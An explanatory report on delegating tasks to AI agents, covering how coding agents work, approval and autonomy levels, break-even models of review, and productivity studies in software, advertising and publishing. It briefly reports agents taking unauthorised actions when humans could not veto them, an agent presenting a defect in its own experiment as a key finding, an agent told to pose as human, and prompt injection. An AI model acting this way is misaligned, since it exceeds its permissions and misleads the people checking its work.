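# Working with AI agents: what people gain in productivity and risk in safety when they hand over multi-step tasks

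## What is an AI agent, and what changes when it takes over a task?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take a series of actions towards a goal set by a person. A language model on its own only produces text, so a surrounding program carries out the actions it requests, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. This lets a person hand over a whole task and check the result, where before they could only ask for advice or for a draft to use themselves. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that the field has no agreed definition of an agent, and uses a similar one based on tools and actions.

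Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls (single actions by an agent, such as running a command or editing a file) from customers' use of its Claude models, and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half. Much of the evidence on delegation therefore comes from code, and a small coding task shows the mechanics well.

### The agent loop

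An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model combines the user's request, the list of available tools and some standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program executes it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This continues until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control then returns to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

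In Anthropic's example of how its coding agent, Claude Code, works, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code (a test is a small program that checks whether other code behaves as intended). The agent first runs the tests, and three fail. It then reads the login file and the test file, edits the login file and runs the tests again. All three pass, so it writes a one-line report and stops. Anthropic counts four turns here, one for each pass through the loop. Bolin would count one, because a turn in Codex runs from the user's message to the agent's reply. The two companies' "per turn" figures therefore can't be compared directly.

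The prompt grows with every step of the loop, and each model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can handle at once. When a long task nears that limit, the program condenses the older material. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation, such as a restriction the user typed at the start, may be lost, and advises keeping lasting rules in a separate file that the program sends with every request. When a tool call is refused, the loop continues. The model receives the refusal as the result of that call, and the agent typically tries another route or reports that it cannot proceed. Whatever a tool returns, including a stranger's web page, enters the same prompt as the user's request. This makes prompt injection possible, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads.

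### From a code change to a release

Fixing a bug is only part of getting the fix to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual process. Developers keep a project's code and its history in a repository, often on the collaboration site GitHub. To change something, a developer works on a branch, a separate version of the code, so that everyone else's version stays the same. The developer records each set of related changes as a commit, with a short description, so that others can follow the change and reverse it if necessary.

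The developer then opens a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before being added to the main program. As GitHub explains in *About pull requests*, automated checks run on the changes, colleagues discuss them line by line, and the developer revises them. Once the required checks and reviews are complete, someone merges the changes into the main branch. Users get the fix when the team publishes a release, which may be weeks later. *About releases* defines a release as a deployable version of the software, packaged for a wider audience to download and use.

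### One bug, fixed twice

Suppose a customer reports that a website rejects her correct password. A developer using a chatbot searches the repository for the file that handles logins, copies the relevant code and the error message into the chat, reads the suggested correction, pastes it into the file and runs the tests. If a test fails, he copies the new error into the chat and tries again. In effect, he executes the tool calls by hand, so his speed limits how fast the loop runs.

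The developer then has to submit the fix. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, even a developer with an assistant built into the code editor still has to create the branch, write the commit messages, upload the changes, open and describe the pull request, get a review and return to the editor to address the comments. That effort can be hard to justify for a trivial bug, which then stays unfixed.

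A developer using GitHub's agent assigns it a bug report, much as he would assign one to a colleague. According to Demirer and colleagues, the agent then starts up on a temporary machine in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification and can merge the changes or ask for revisions. He writes a few sentences at the start and reviews a finished proposal at the end. He no longer does the searching, pasting, testing and retrying in between, or the clerical work of managing branches and commits.

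### What stays with the person

The user still has to specify the task. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* advises users to brief the agent as they would a capable colleague, giving it context and direction and letting it find the right files and commands. This saves typing, but an agent that misreads the goal can take dozens of steps based on that mistake before anyone checks.

Approving actions is the part of the job that has changed most in the past year. In its manual mode, Claude Code shows an approval prompt, a request to allow one action, before each file edit and each command. At the other extreme is auto-approve, which lets the agent act without these prompts. In February 2026 Anthropic still described step-by-step approval as the default, though experienced users were already switching it off more often than beginners. Recent versions of Claude Code start in an "auto" mode, in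 which a separate automatic check, called a classifier, reviews most actions in the background and blocks those it rates as risky. The user can still interrupt the agent at any time and undo its file edits, but cannot undo its effects on remote systems such as databases.

GitHub requires human approval at a different point. When its agent changes a project, the project's automated workflows, which may hold passwords and access keys, do not run until a person clicks to allow them. This also delays the test results. Since March 2026, administrators have been able to waive the approval, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026).

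By default, a person still has to review the finished change. In *Review output from Copilot*, GitHub tells users to check the agent's pull requests thoroughly before merging. Where a project requires approvals, approval from the person who assigned the task to the agent does not count, so one delegated bug fix can take up two people's time. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's own code review count towards the required approvals, and to restrict this to certain files. The setting is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

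Two large open-source projects hold the human contributor responsible for what an AI agent produces. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to sign a contribution, because only a human can legally certify where the code comes from and that the project may use it. The human submitter must review everything the AI wrote and take full responsibility for it. LLVM, a project that builds compilers (programs that translate source code for machines to run), likewise treats the contributor as the author, and it bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. Its rules are meant to protect maintainers' time more than to meet legal requirements, since people who submit AI output without reading it shift the work to the reviewers. Both projects wrote their rules for volunteers who receive code from strangers, and a company with its own staff may well set different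 ones.

### Three generations of tools

Demirer and colleagues sort AI coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete became widely available in June 2022, when GitHub launched Copilot, which suggested code as the developer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and by September 2023 Copilot and the code editor Cursor had built-in chat windows, though the developer still directed every step. Agents that work alongside the developer arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, watches the agent edit files and run tests, and approves or corrects its work along the way. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that works alone and reports back, the kind that fixed the login bug above. At first each task produced a pull request. Since March 2026, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026), the agent can also work on a branch without opening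 a pull request until the developer decides the changes are ready.

Demirer and colleagues describe three generations of AI coding tools, each of which handles more of the steps towards a software release. Autocomplete only speeds up writing code. An agent working alongside the developer produces code and whole files for the developer to review, and helps somewhat with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising changes. An agent working alone produces the commits and pull requests too. None of the three takes over assembling projects or publishing releases. In practice the two kinds of agent overlap, since Codex and Claude Code can work either way. The modes differ mostly in the size of the task and how closely the person watches.

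As of late 2026, a Copilot subscriber can have the agent research a repository, plan a change, fix bugs, add features, extend tests and update documentation, or set it to start by itself on a schedule or whenever someone files a report. GitHub limits each session to 59 minutes and each task to one repository and one pull request, but these are product limits, and the models can manage longer work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, would succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and stronger models have come out since. Use has grown as well. Anthropic puts the average at 20 hours a week per Claude Code user, based on a study of sessions up to April 2026.

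### A scale of autonomy

Autonomy here means how far an agent proceeds without a person deciding or approving its steps. Engineers have graded machines this way for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and to the levels of driving automation that car makers use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels for agents by what the user still has to do. It illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request for a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States.

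| Level | User's role | Who leads, and what the user controls | The research report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent acts only on request | The user does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on demand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's work or take it over | The agent reads and summarises reports; the user keeps the hypotheses and the data analysis |
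| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences; the user can request changes | The agent asks which literature to explore further and whether its references are reliable |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only for obstacles, credentials and consequential actions | The agent picks sources and data, then asks for a login and a yes to the format it has chosen |
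| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the logs and switch it off | The agent delivers the full report with analysis and figures |

The main point of Feng and colleagues' scheme is that autonomy is the designer's decision, separate from the model's capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a weak one that runs unattended on simple calculations has a lot. One product can therefore occupy several levels. For example, a Claude Code user can raise the agent's autonomy with a keystroke, by switching from manual approval to auto mode, without changing the model.

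When moving from the second level to the third, the user may lose the ability to take over the work directly and have to ask for changes instead. At the fourth level, oversight (what a person does to direct, check, stop or correct an agent) shrinks to answering the agent's requests. Feng and colleagues, who placed the coding agent Devin at this level in June 2025, worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever appears. They see little reason to build fifth-level agents for most purposes, because small errors can compound over many steps with no one to catch them. They make exceptions for closed test environments and for material so complex that a user's interventions would make the result worse.

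*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. This depends largely on the definition, since an agent that runs for hours unwatched is still below level five if its user could have stepped in. The survey also covers scales that grade the agent's performance or role instead of the user's role. Their labels can be confusing, because the "consultant" in one scale is an AI that waits for a human to call on it, while Feng and colleagues use the word for a human working with an agent that takes the lead.

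### How researchers measure the effect

Much of the evidence on whether these tools make people more productive comes from two study designs. In one, the randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which people or tasks get the tool, then compare the results of the two groups. Other differences between the groups tend to even out because the assignment is random, so the remaining gap measures the tool's effect.

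In a before-and-after comparison with a control group, researchers measure the change in output among people who chose to adopt a tool and compare it with the change among similar people who did not. This method can cover far more people than a trial and follow them in their ordinary work, but its results are only as reliable as the match between the groups. A developer may well adopt a new tool just as a busy project begins, for example, so their output might have risen anyway.

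Demirer and colleagues use the second design on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. By 2025 many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately, so the researchers match each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. The earlier developer must have been similarly active on the matching date and over the 12 weeks before it. The researchers also run the same analysis on coding tools that contain no AI, to see whether adopting any new tool would produce an apparent gain. Because the matches are a year apart, anything else that changed in software development between the two years can affect the estimate.

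## When does handing a task to an agent save time?

Delegating a task to an agent spares a person the work but adds the smaller jobs of writing instructions and checking the result. The result may also not be good enough to use. A short formula shows how these factors trade off.

### The break-even point

Suppose a task takes H minutes by hand. Delegating it takes s minutes to specify and r minutes to review, and the result is acceptable with probability p. If it is not acceptable, the person throws it away and does the task by hand. The expected time is then

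s + r + (1 − p)H

Delegation therefore saves time overall when the manual work time the agent is expected to save (pH) exceeds the time spent instructing it and checking its work (s + r).

In an invented example, H is 120 minutes, s is 10, r is 20 and p is 0.7. The person spends 30 minutes seven times in ten and 150 minutes the other three, so the average is 66 minutes, a little over half the time the task takes by hand. Break-even is at p = 0.25, so even an agent that fails almost three times in four would save a little time. But on a 25-minute task with the same s and r, even a perfect agent would lose time.

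### When review misses mistakes

So far the reviewer catches every bad result. In practice people miss some, so let m be the probability that a bad result gets through, and D the minutes it later costs to put right. The expected time becomes

s + r + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mD]

If review misses half of the bad results and each missed one adds 600 minutes, the average time per task rises from 66 minutes to 138, which is longer than doing the task by hand. The agent's success rate hasn't changed, but it now has to be above 75% for handing over the task to save time.

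The person could also skip review, which takes s + (1 − p)D. The table compares the options, again with invented numbers and with m = 0.5 throughout.

| Agent's success rate | Cost of a missed error | Delegate and review | Delegate, no review | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 600 min | 138 min | 190 min | 120 min |
| 95% | 600 min | 48 min | 40 min | 120 min |
| 95% | 6,000 min | 183 min | 310 min | 120 min |

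In the middle row, skipping review makes sense because checking takes 20 minutes per task and prevents only 12 minutes of later trouble on average. In the bottom row, the same agent does the same work, but a missed error causes ten times as much trouble. Review now saves much more time than it takes, but doing the task by hand still takes less time overall than delegating it, with or without review, until the agent's success rate passes about 97%. So the stakes matter as much as the agent's accuracy, and they can be very high if the agent can, say, delete a company's live data.

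People understandably stop checking a good agent, because nearly every review finds nothing. If the agent succeeds on 95% of tasks and the reviewer misses half the errors, the reviewer catches an average of one bad result in 40 tasks, after 800 minutes of reading. Reviewing feels the same whether a missed error wastes 600 minutes or 6,000. The harm from skipping a review comes later and may fall on somebody else. People can therefore get into the habit of skipping reviews on low-stakes work, where that makes sense, and keep doing it when the stakes are high.

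*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who chooses how long to check the AI's work. Longer checks find more errors, with diminishing returns. A worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through the same share of errors however good the AI is, until it is good enough to use without checking. Up to that point, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the worker checks less.

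In Lijo's example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through. Checking stops saving time once the error rate falls below 0.85%. To establish with 95% confidence that an AI is that reliable, someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes a task at first, but loses 33.5 minutes once the time lost later is included. A worker who underestimates its reliability by the same factor loses only about 7 minutes.

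Lijo tested part of this by having AI reviewers check one-page financial briefs written by another AI. Each brief had nine figures, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong one. When Lijo told the reviewers the true error rate, they let no wrong figures through. When he told them the rate was 3%, they looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. This supports the prediction that over-trust makes work faster and worse, but the reviewers were all one model with the costs written into its instructions, so people may behave differently.

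Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes on average, against 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% got the right answer, against 84.5%. Lijo calculates that the help was worth having only if a wrong answer wasted less than about 47 minutes later on. The experiment also shows a flaw in the simple formula, which assumes that people working by hand make no mistakes. The formula should count only how many more errors remain in the finished work with an agent than without one.

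### OpenAI's version of the calculation

OpenAI's researchers applied nearly the same formula to real work in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and had other experts compare AI models' results with the professionals' own, without being told which was which. For 220 of these tasks, the professionals estimated that they took 404 minutes on average, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a result. The researchers then imagined a person who tries the model once, reviews the result and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't better than a professional's.

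GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times faster than the professionals, and the experts preferred its work 39% of the time. After counting the time professionals would spend reviewing its work and redoing it when necessary, GPT-5 made them only 1.12 times faster, taking about 360 minutes instead of 404. GPT-4o, an older model whose work the experts preferred only 12.5% of the time, would have made the professionals slower. On these figures, a model needs to succeed about 28% of the time to break even.

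The calculation counts any result that fails to beat the professional's as worthless, but when experts looked again at GPT-5's losing entries, they most often judged the work usable but weaker. Lijo therefore treats the speedup of 1.12 times as the lower end of a range. If fixing failed drafts took no time, GPT-5 would speed the work up 3.56 times, which is the most it could achieve unless review got faster.

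The calculation is generous in other respects. It includes no time for specifying the task, because the prompts already contained everything the model needed. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse, so spending less time on instructions can lead to more failed results. The calculation also assumes that reviewers miss nothing, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores the damage from catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Experts found such mistakes in about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries, or less than 2% of all tasks. But if reviewers missed half of them and each missed mistake led to a loss of 6,000 minutes (both invented figures), the average loss could reach about 50 minutes per task, more than the 44 minutes saved.

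### Retries, parallel agents and practice

The simple formula covers only one attempt, but a person can ask the agent to try again. If every attempt has an independent 70% chance of success and takes another 30 minutes of instructing and reviewing, the average in the first example falls from 66 minutes to 43. With unlimited retries, GPT-5's speed-up in GDPval rises from 1.12 to 1.39. GPT-4o's figure falls from 0.87 to 0.46, because each retry with an agent below break-even loses more time on average. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misunderstood the task once may well misunderstand it again. But people also learn from each failure. Patwardhan and colleagues think their figures understate the speed-up because professionals would correct their prompts and get quicker at reviewing.

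The formula also leaves out what the person does while the agent works. Someone running several agents can instruct or review one while the others work. If instructing and reviewing take 30 minutes of their time per task, they can handle at most 16 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents they run, compared with four by hand. They also have to redo the tasks that the agents fail, which lowers the total.

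### How often is the result acceptable?

Estimates of p vary widely with the kind of work and the standard used to judge it. The research group Epoch AI tested agents on tasks its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the work as it would an employee's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six recent models met that standard.

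*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models in the previous round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Epoch would still have rejected every one of those results or sent it back for changes, so the success rate was zero by a strict pass-or-fail rule. But much of the work was sound, and fixing the rest may take far less time than starting again. An agent that never passes can therefore still save time if its mistakes are easy to find.

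Handing a task to an agent doesn't always save time. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. This is a silent defect, an error that causes no failed test or other visible warning, and a reviewer who read only the conclusions would have missed it. Agents are more likely to save time on simple jobs. Epoch dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

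Agents still fail at most freelance projects, but their success rate is rising fast. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), human judges compared agents' work with that of paid professionals on projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test launched. At 15.8%, delegating a ten-hour project saves time on average only if instructions and review together take less than about 95 minutes, assuming a person has to do the project from scratch when the agent fails.

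At the other end, the best agent scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting in *APEX Benchmarks*, by Mercor, a company that builds such tests with professionals. The type of task probably explains part of the gap, since Hong and colleagues also found that agents did better on clearly defined work than on open-ended work. None of these figures can be used as p for a particular person's tasks. That person would get a better estimate by counting how many of an agent's results pass a careful check.

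### Do a person and an AI do better together?

Older research gives reason to doubt that people improve an agent's work by reviewing it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. This is a demanding comparison, because a pair can outperform the person and still do worse than the AI alone. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone is a professor, combinations were most promising for creating content and for tasks that people do better than AI. They often fell short in decision-making.

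One likely reason is that a person who knows less than the AI about a question cannot reliably tell which of its answers to overrule. But most of the experiments predate agents, and many tested AI that advised on a single decision, so they provide little evidence about a person who can redirect an agent halfway through a long task.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies that situation by running the same tasks with different amounts of human involvement. Its 397 tasks include coding, research proposals, customer service and bargaining. GPT-4.1 simulates the humans, and the agents run on five models that are old by late-2026 standards. On average, agents had a success rate 8.4 percentage points higher when they worked as equal partners with the simulated human than when they worked alone. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rose from 13.3% to 66.7% on research tasks but fell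 from 16.1% to 9.7% on airline bookings. The weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained nothing, apparently because it couldn't make use of the help.

More involvement did not always help. In coding and research, the researchers also had the simulated human volunteer information at a fixed point instead of waiting for the agent to ask. With this change, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to help that came too early or distracted the agent. The kind of involvement also mattered. On tasks with actions that needed permission, a human veto prevented every unauthorised action. When the simulated human could only answer questions or only comment on drafts, agents took an unauthorised action in about half the tasks.

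These gains may not carry over to real people. The designers deliberately gave the simulated human information that the agent lacked, so some of the benefit was built in, and GPT-4.1 doesn't get tired or bored. The test also measures success rather than human time, so it doesn't show whether people become more productive. By the simple formula, an 8.4-point higher success rate on a two-hour task saves about ten minutes. If the person spends longer than that taking part, they would do better to leave the agent alone and check the result, unless missing an error would have serious consequences.

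## What happens to writing and design work when people team up with agents?

Experiments on AI and writing began with chatbots. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that using one cut the time people needed for writing tasks by about 40%, and that less skilled workers gained the most. An agent can also do part of the work itself, such as editing the text or choosing a picture, while its human partner thinks about something else. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, tested this kind of teamwork on 2,234 people making online advertisements. Their figures have changed between drafts, and the latest version is from October 2026.

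### The advertising experiment

The participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In October 2024, each had 40 minutes to make as many ads as possible for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to work with another person or an AI agent, and didn't tell them which until the end. All teams used the same shared page, where either partner could chat, edit the ad's text, pick one of seven stock photos or generate a new image with DALL-E 3. Participants earned $9 and could win $100 prizes based on both the number and the quality of their ads, which gave them a reason not to submit poor ones.

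The agent ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. Every ten seconds, the program prompted it to send a message, change the text, change the image or wait. It could do everything a human partner could except submit an ad. Its instructions were to ask its partner before every action, so it had far less autonomy than an agent that works alone and reports back. It was also instructed to pretend to be human, but 94.5% of its human partners believed afterwards that it was an AI.

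The teams made 11,024 ads, which another 1,168 people rated on seven-point scales. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times and drew 7,546 clicks.

| Outcome | Effect of having an agent as a partner instead of a person |
|---|---|
| Ads per worker | 50% more |
| Text quality, as rated | 0.32 points higher |
| Image quality, as rated | 0.14 points lower |
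| Raters' likelihood of clicking | No significant difference |
| Variety of the ads' text | Lower |
| Messages sent per participant | 56% more |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Delegation (share of the writing left to the partner) | 17% more (58% instead of 50%) |
| Click rate, cost per click and viewing time on X | No significant difference |

People working with an agent wrote more to their partner and less in the ad. The agent was instructed to keep asking questions and seeking confirmation, which may explain part of the extra chat.

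### What "50% more per worker" means

In the experiment, a person with an agent made 5.8 ads on average, more than the 3.8 per person in a human pair but fewer than the pair's total of 7.6.

The pair used 80 minutes of human time, or 10.5 minutes per ad. The person with an agent used 6.9 minutes per ad, about a third less. That time includes instructing the agent and checking its work, the two demands on human time in the break-even model. An employer with two workers could give each an agent and, at the same rate, get about 11.6 ads instead of 7.6.

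However, the experiment had no group of people working alone, so it can't show how much the agent contributed. If a person alone would have made 5.8 ads in 40 minutes, the agent added nothing, and the whole gap comes from the extra work of coordinating two people. Human pairs did have such work. For example, both members had to confirm each submission, while the agent had no say in it. Ju and Aral point to earlier studies in which people were more productive with AI tools than alone, and conclude that the agent partly replaces a second person. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that someone who now works alone would produce 50% more with an agent.

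### Better text, but no more clicks

The raters judged whether an ad's text was "present, clear, relevant, and engaging". Teams with an agent were 15 to 17 percentage points more likely to fill in each part of the text, so some of their advantage may come from leaving fewer parts blank. Ju and Aral suggest that GPT-4o was poor at judging which images attract attention, whereas two people could discuss an image until both found it acceptable. Ju and Aral expect AI to get better at this.

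On X, ads from the two kinds of team did about equally well. Each extra point for text quality went with a 3.5% higher click rate and 5.5% more time spent viewing the report, whoever made the ad. From this, Ju and Aral estimate that agents raised the click rate by about 1% and viewing time by about 2% by improving the text. But the estimate assumes that better text caused the extra clicks and viewing time, and the experiment did not assign text quality at random. At the average click rate of 0.14%, the gain would also be only one extra click for roughly every 70,000 times an ad appears.

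### Does it help to delegate more?

The experiment randomly assigned partners, but participants chose how much to delegate and how to talk to their partner, so the results on delegation and communication are correlations. Among participants with an agent, those who delegated more of the writing had higher-rated text, but they made fewer ads and their ads were more alike.

Ju and Aral also report that people did better with an agent when they kept their messages to the task, while friendly conversation was associated with higher output in human pairs. They acknowledge that people who are comfortable with AI may be better at both the messages and the ads. The link between task-related messages and output was also weak among people with an agent. They estimate that someone who sent only task-related messages would make about half an ad more than someone who sent none. In human pairs, the same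 difference was associated with about four fewer ads.

The paper's analysis found no clear link between communication style and variety. That doesn't show that teams with task-focused messages made ads as varied as those of human pairs, though the paper's summary states that these teams escaped the loss of variety.

### Procter & Gamble's experiment with a chat tool

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports an experiment that did include people working alone. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for their own business units (776 provided complete data). The experiment randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The AI was a chat tool built on GPT-4 that gave advice and drafted text but did not work on a shared document as an agent would.

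Experts scored the proposals without knowing how the participants had worked. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored about 6% higher, and people with AI scored about 10% higher, whether they worked alone or in pairs. One person with the chat tool did about as well as two people without it. But the difference between pairs with AI and pairs without it was not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether the tool helped people who already had a partner.

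AI clearly helped people who worked alone in the Procter & Gamble experiment, which makes it more likely that the agent in the advertising experiment contributed something. The Procter & Gamble result can't confirm the 50% figure, because that experiment compared the quality of one finished proposal rather than how much work people got through.

Participants began with five ideas and chose one to develop. AI improved the ideas but not the choice between them. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% of the time for participants with AI. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the tool's approving answers may have made people less critical, or that they understood ideas less well when they hadn't developed them alone. The better ideas more than made up for the weaker choices. Many participants kept more than three quarters of the AI's sentences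 in their final proposal, while others used it only for brainstorming and kept none.

A human partner still seemed to help people produce exceptional ideas. About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal that ranked in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% of people working alone without AI. People working alone with AI were not significantly more likely to do so than those working alone without it.

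### Newer agents

Both experiments took place in 2024, and trials of newer agents in creative work are still hard to find. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) notes that randomised experiments on AI in design have focused on outcomes such as creativity rather than time saved. It lists reasons AI might not save designers time, including poor output, too little knowledge of the people a design is for, and the mental strain of managing the tools. Research on writing has a similar gap. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most studies put a person in charge of the text and use AI for suggestions, although AI can now run most of the process.

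In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study of data analysis, 20 professionals used the same agentic tool to take a company's hiring test for data scientists. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, and completed less as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so delegation alone may not explain these differences. Errors may also be harder to spot in an analysis than in an ad, where anyone can read the headline and look at the picture.

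### Why AI-assisted work looks more alike

To measure variety, Ju and Aral used a model that turns each ad's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far each ad was from the average for the same kind of team. Ads made with an agent were closer to their average, so they were more alike. This matters to a business that wants several different ideas to test, though it may not matter to one that needs a single good ad.

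The pattern also appears outside advertising. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on variety in AI output, describes it within single models, across different models and in texts that people write with AI. In one study it covers, people wrote less varied essays with models trained to follow human preferences than with models without that training. The training that makes a model helpful may therefore also make its suggestions more predictable.

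Researchers disagree about how similar the models' ideas are. Those who described an "Artificial Hivemind" asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and the answers fell into two main groups. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined 750 such metaphors from 15 models. It argues that the usual similarity thresholds can't distinguish models that have run out of ideas from models that are answering the same prompt in a shared style. In the advertising experiment, the human pairs had the same brief and still produced more varied text, so the brief alone can't explain the difference. A shared style might explain it, because the measure picks up wording as well as ideas.

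At Procter & Gamble, the gap between the best and worst of the five ideas was as wide with AI as without it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* treats this as evidence that AI did not make ideas more similar, but ideas can differ in quality and still be alike. Other results from the same experiment suggest that some differences did shrink. Research staff working alone without AI proposed more technical ideas than commercial staff did, but this difference largely disappeared when they used AI. That helps a company that wants balanced proposals, but the company may lose some of the variety it gets from asking different departments.

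One remedy is to ask AI for many more ideas, since each costs almost nothing. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that larger batches of AI product ideas covered steadily more of the possible range and approached the coverage of human ideas. But someone then has to choose from a longer list, and Procter & Gamble's AI users did worse at choosing. Ju and Aral suggest that people brainstorm without AI first, then use the agent to carry out the ideas.

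### What more output does to a market

When many people produce more at once, as has happened with books, they compete for the same buyers. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran an AI detector on 1,000-word previews from a sample of books. It found almost no AI text in books released up to 2022, but some in more than 60% of new books by late 2025. The data can't show whether the writers used agents or chatbots.

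The average new book became less popular. After allowing for category and release date, books with AI text attracted 61% fewer reader ratings, which Reimers and Waldfogel use as a stand-in for sales. They also had lower star ratings. But because there were so many more books, the number of moderately popular ones rose. Each month's 200 most popular new titles in each category were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked titles were more popular. Software shows a similar gap between how much people produce and how much others use.

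Readers have gained a little overall. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025, when releases were three times their 2022 level. In the first version, from January 2026, they had estimated a possible long-run gain of 25% to 50%, but without a direct measure of which books contained AI text.

Most of the difference in popularity comes from who uses AI. New authors and those whose earlier books sold poorly were the most likely to use it. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap was only 35% to 40% as large, and it narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Established authors also released more books than before, so the large increase in new titles did not drive them out.

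Authors who use AI heavily may earn less from each book. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published novels released since January 2023, using sales records and the full text of each book. Books with more than a quarter AI text made up 20% of the titles but earned only 11% of the revenue. These books' share of sales grew from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026. Of the 385 author names that kept publishing such books, 287 released more books per month than before they started.

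Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew only ninefold. These figures exaggerate the market's growth, because the sample contains no books from before 2023 and so starts almost empty. A better comparison uses each book's first 90 days on sale, plus any advance orders. On that measure, revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight.

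The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where books without AI text earned 35% more. AI text appeared latest in this group of genres and was least common there. This fits with AI books taking sales from human ones, but readers' tastes may have shifted for other reasons over the same two years.

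## Do coding agents make software developers faster?

To apply the break-even formula to real work, researchers need to know how long a task takes with an agent and how long it would have taken without one. The nonprofit METR has tried several ways of measuring this for software. AI slowed experienced developers down in METR's first trial and seemed to speed them up in the second, but by then many developers refused to work without it.

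### The trial of early 2025

Earlier trials found that AI made programmers up to 56% faster on set exercises, such as writing a very basic web server. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 16 developers did their own work instead. They had contributed to their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

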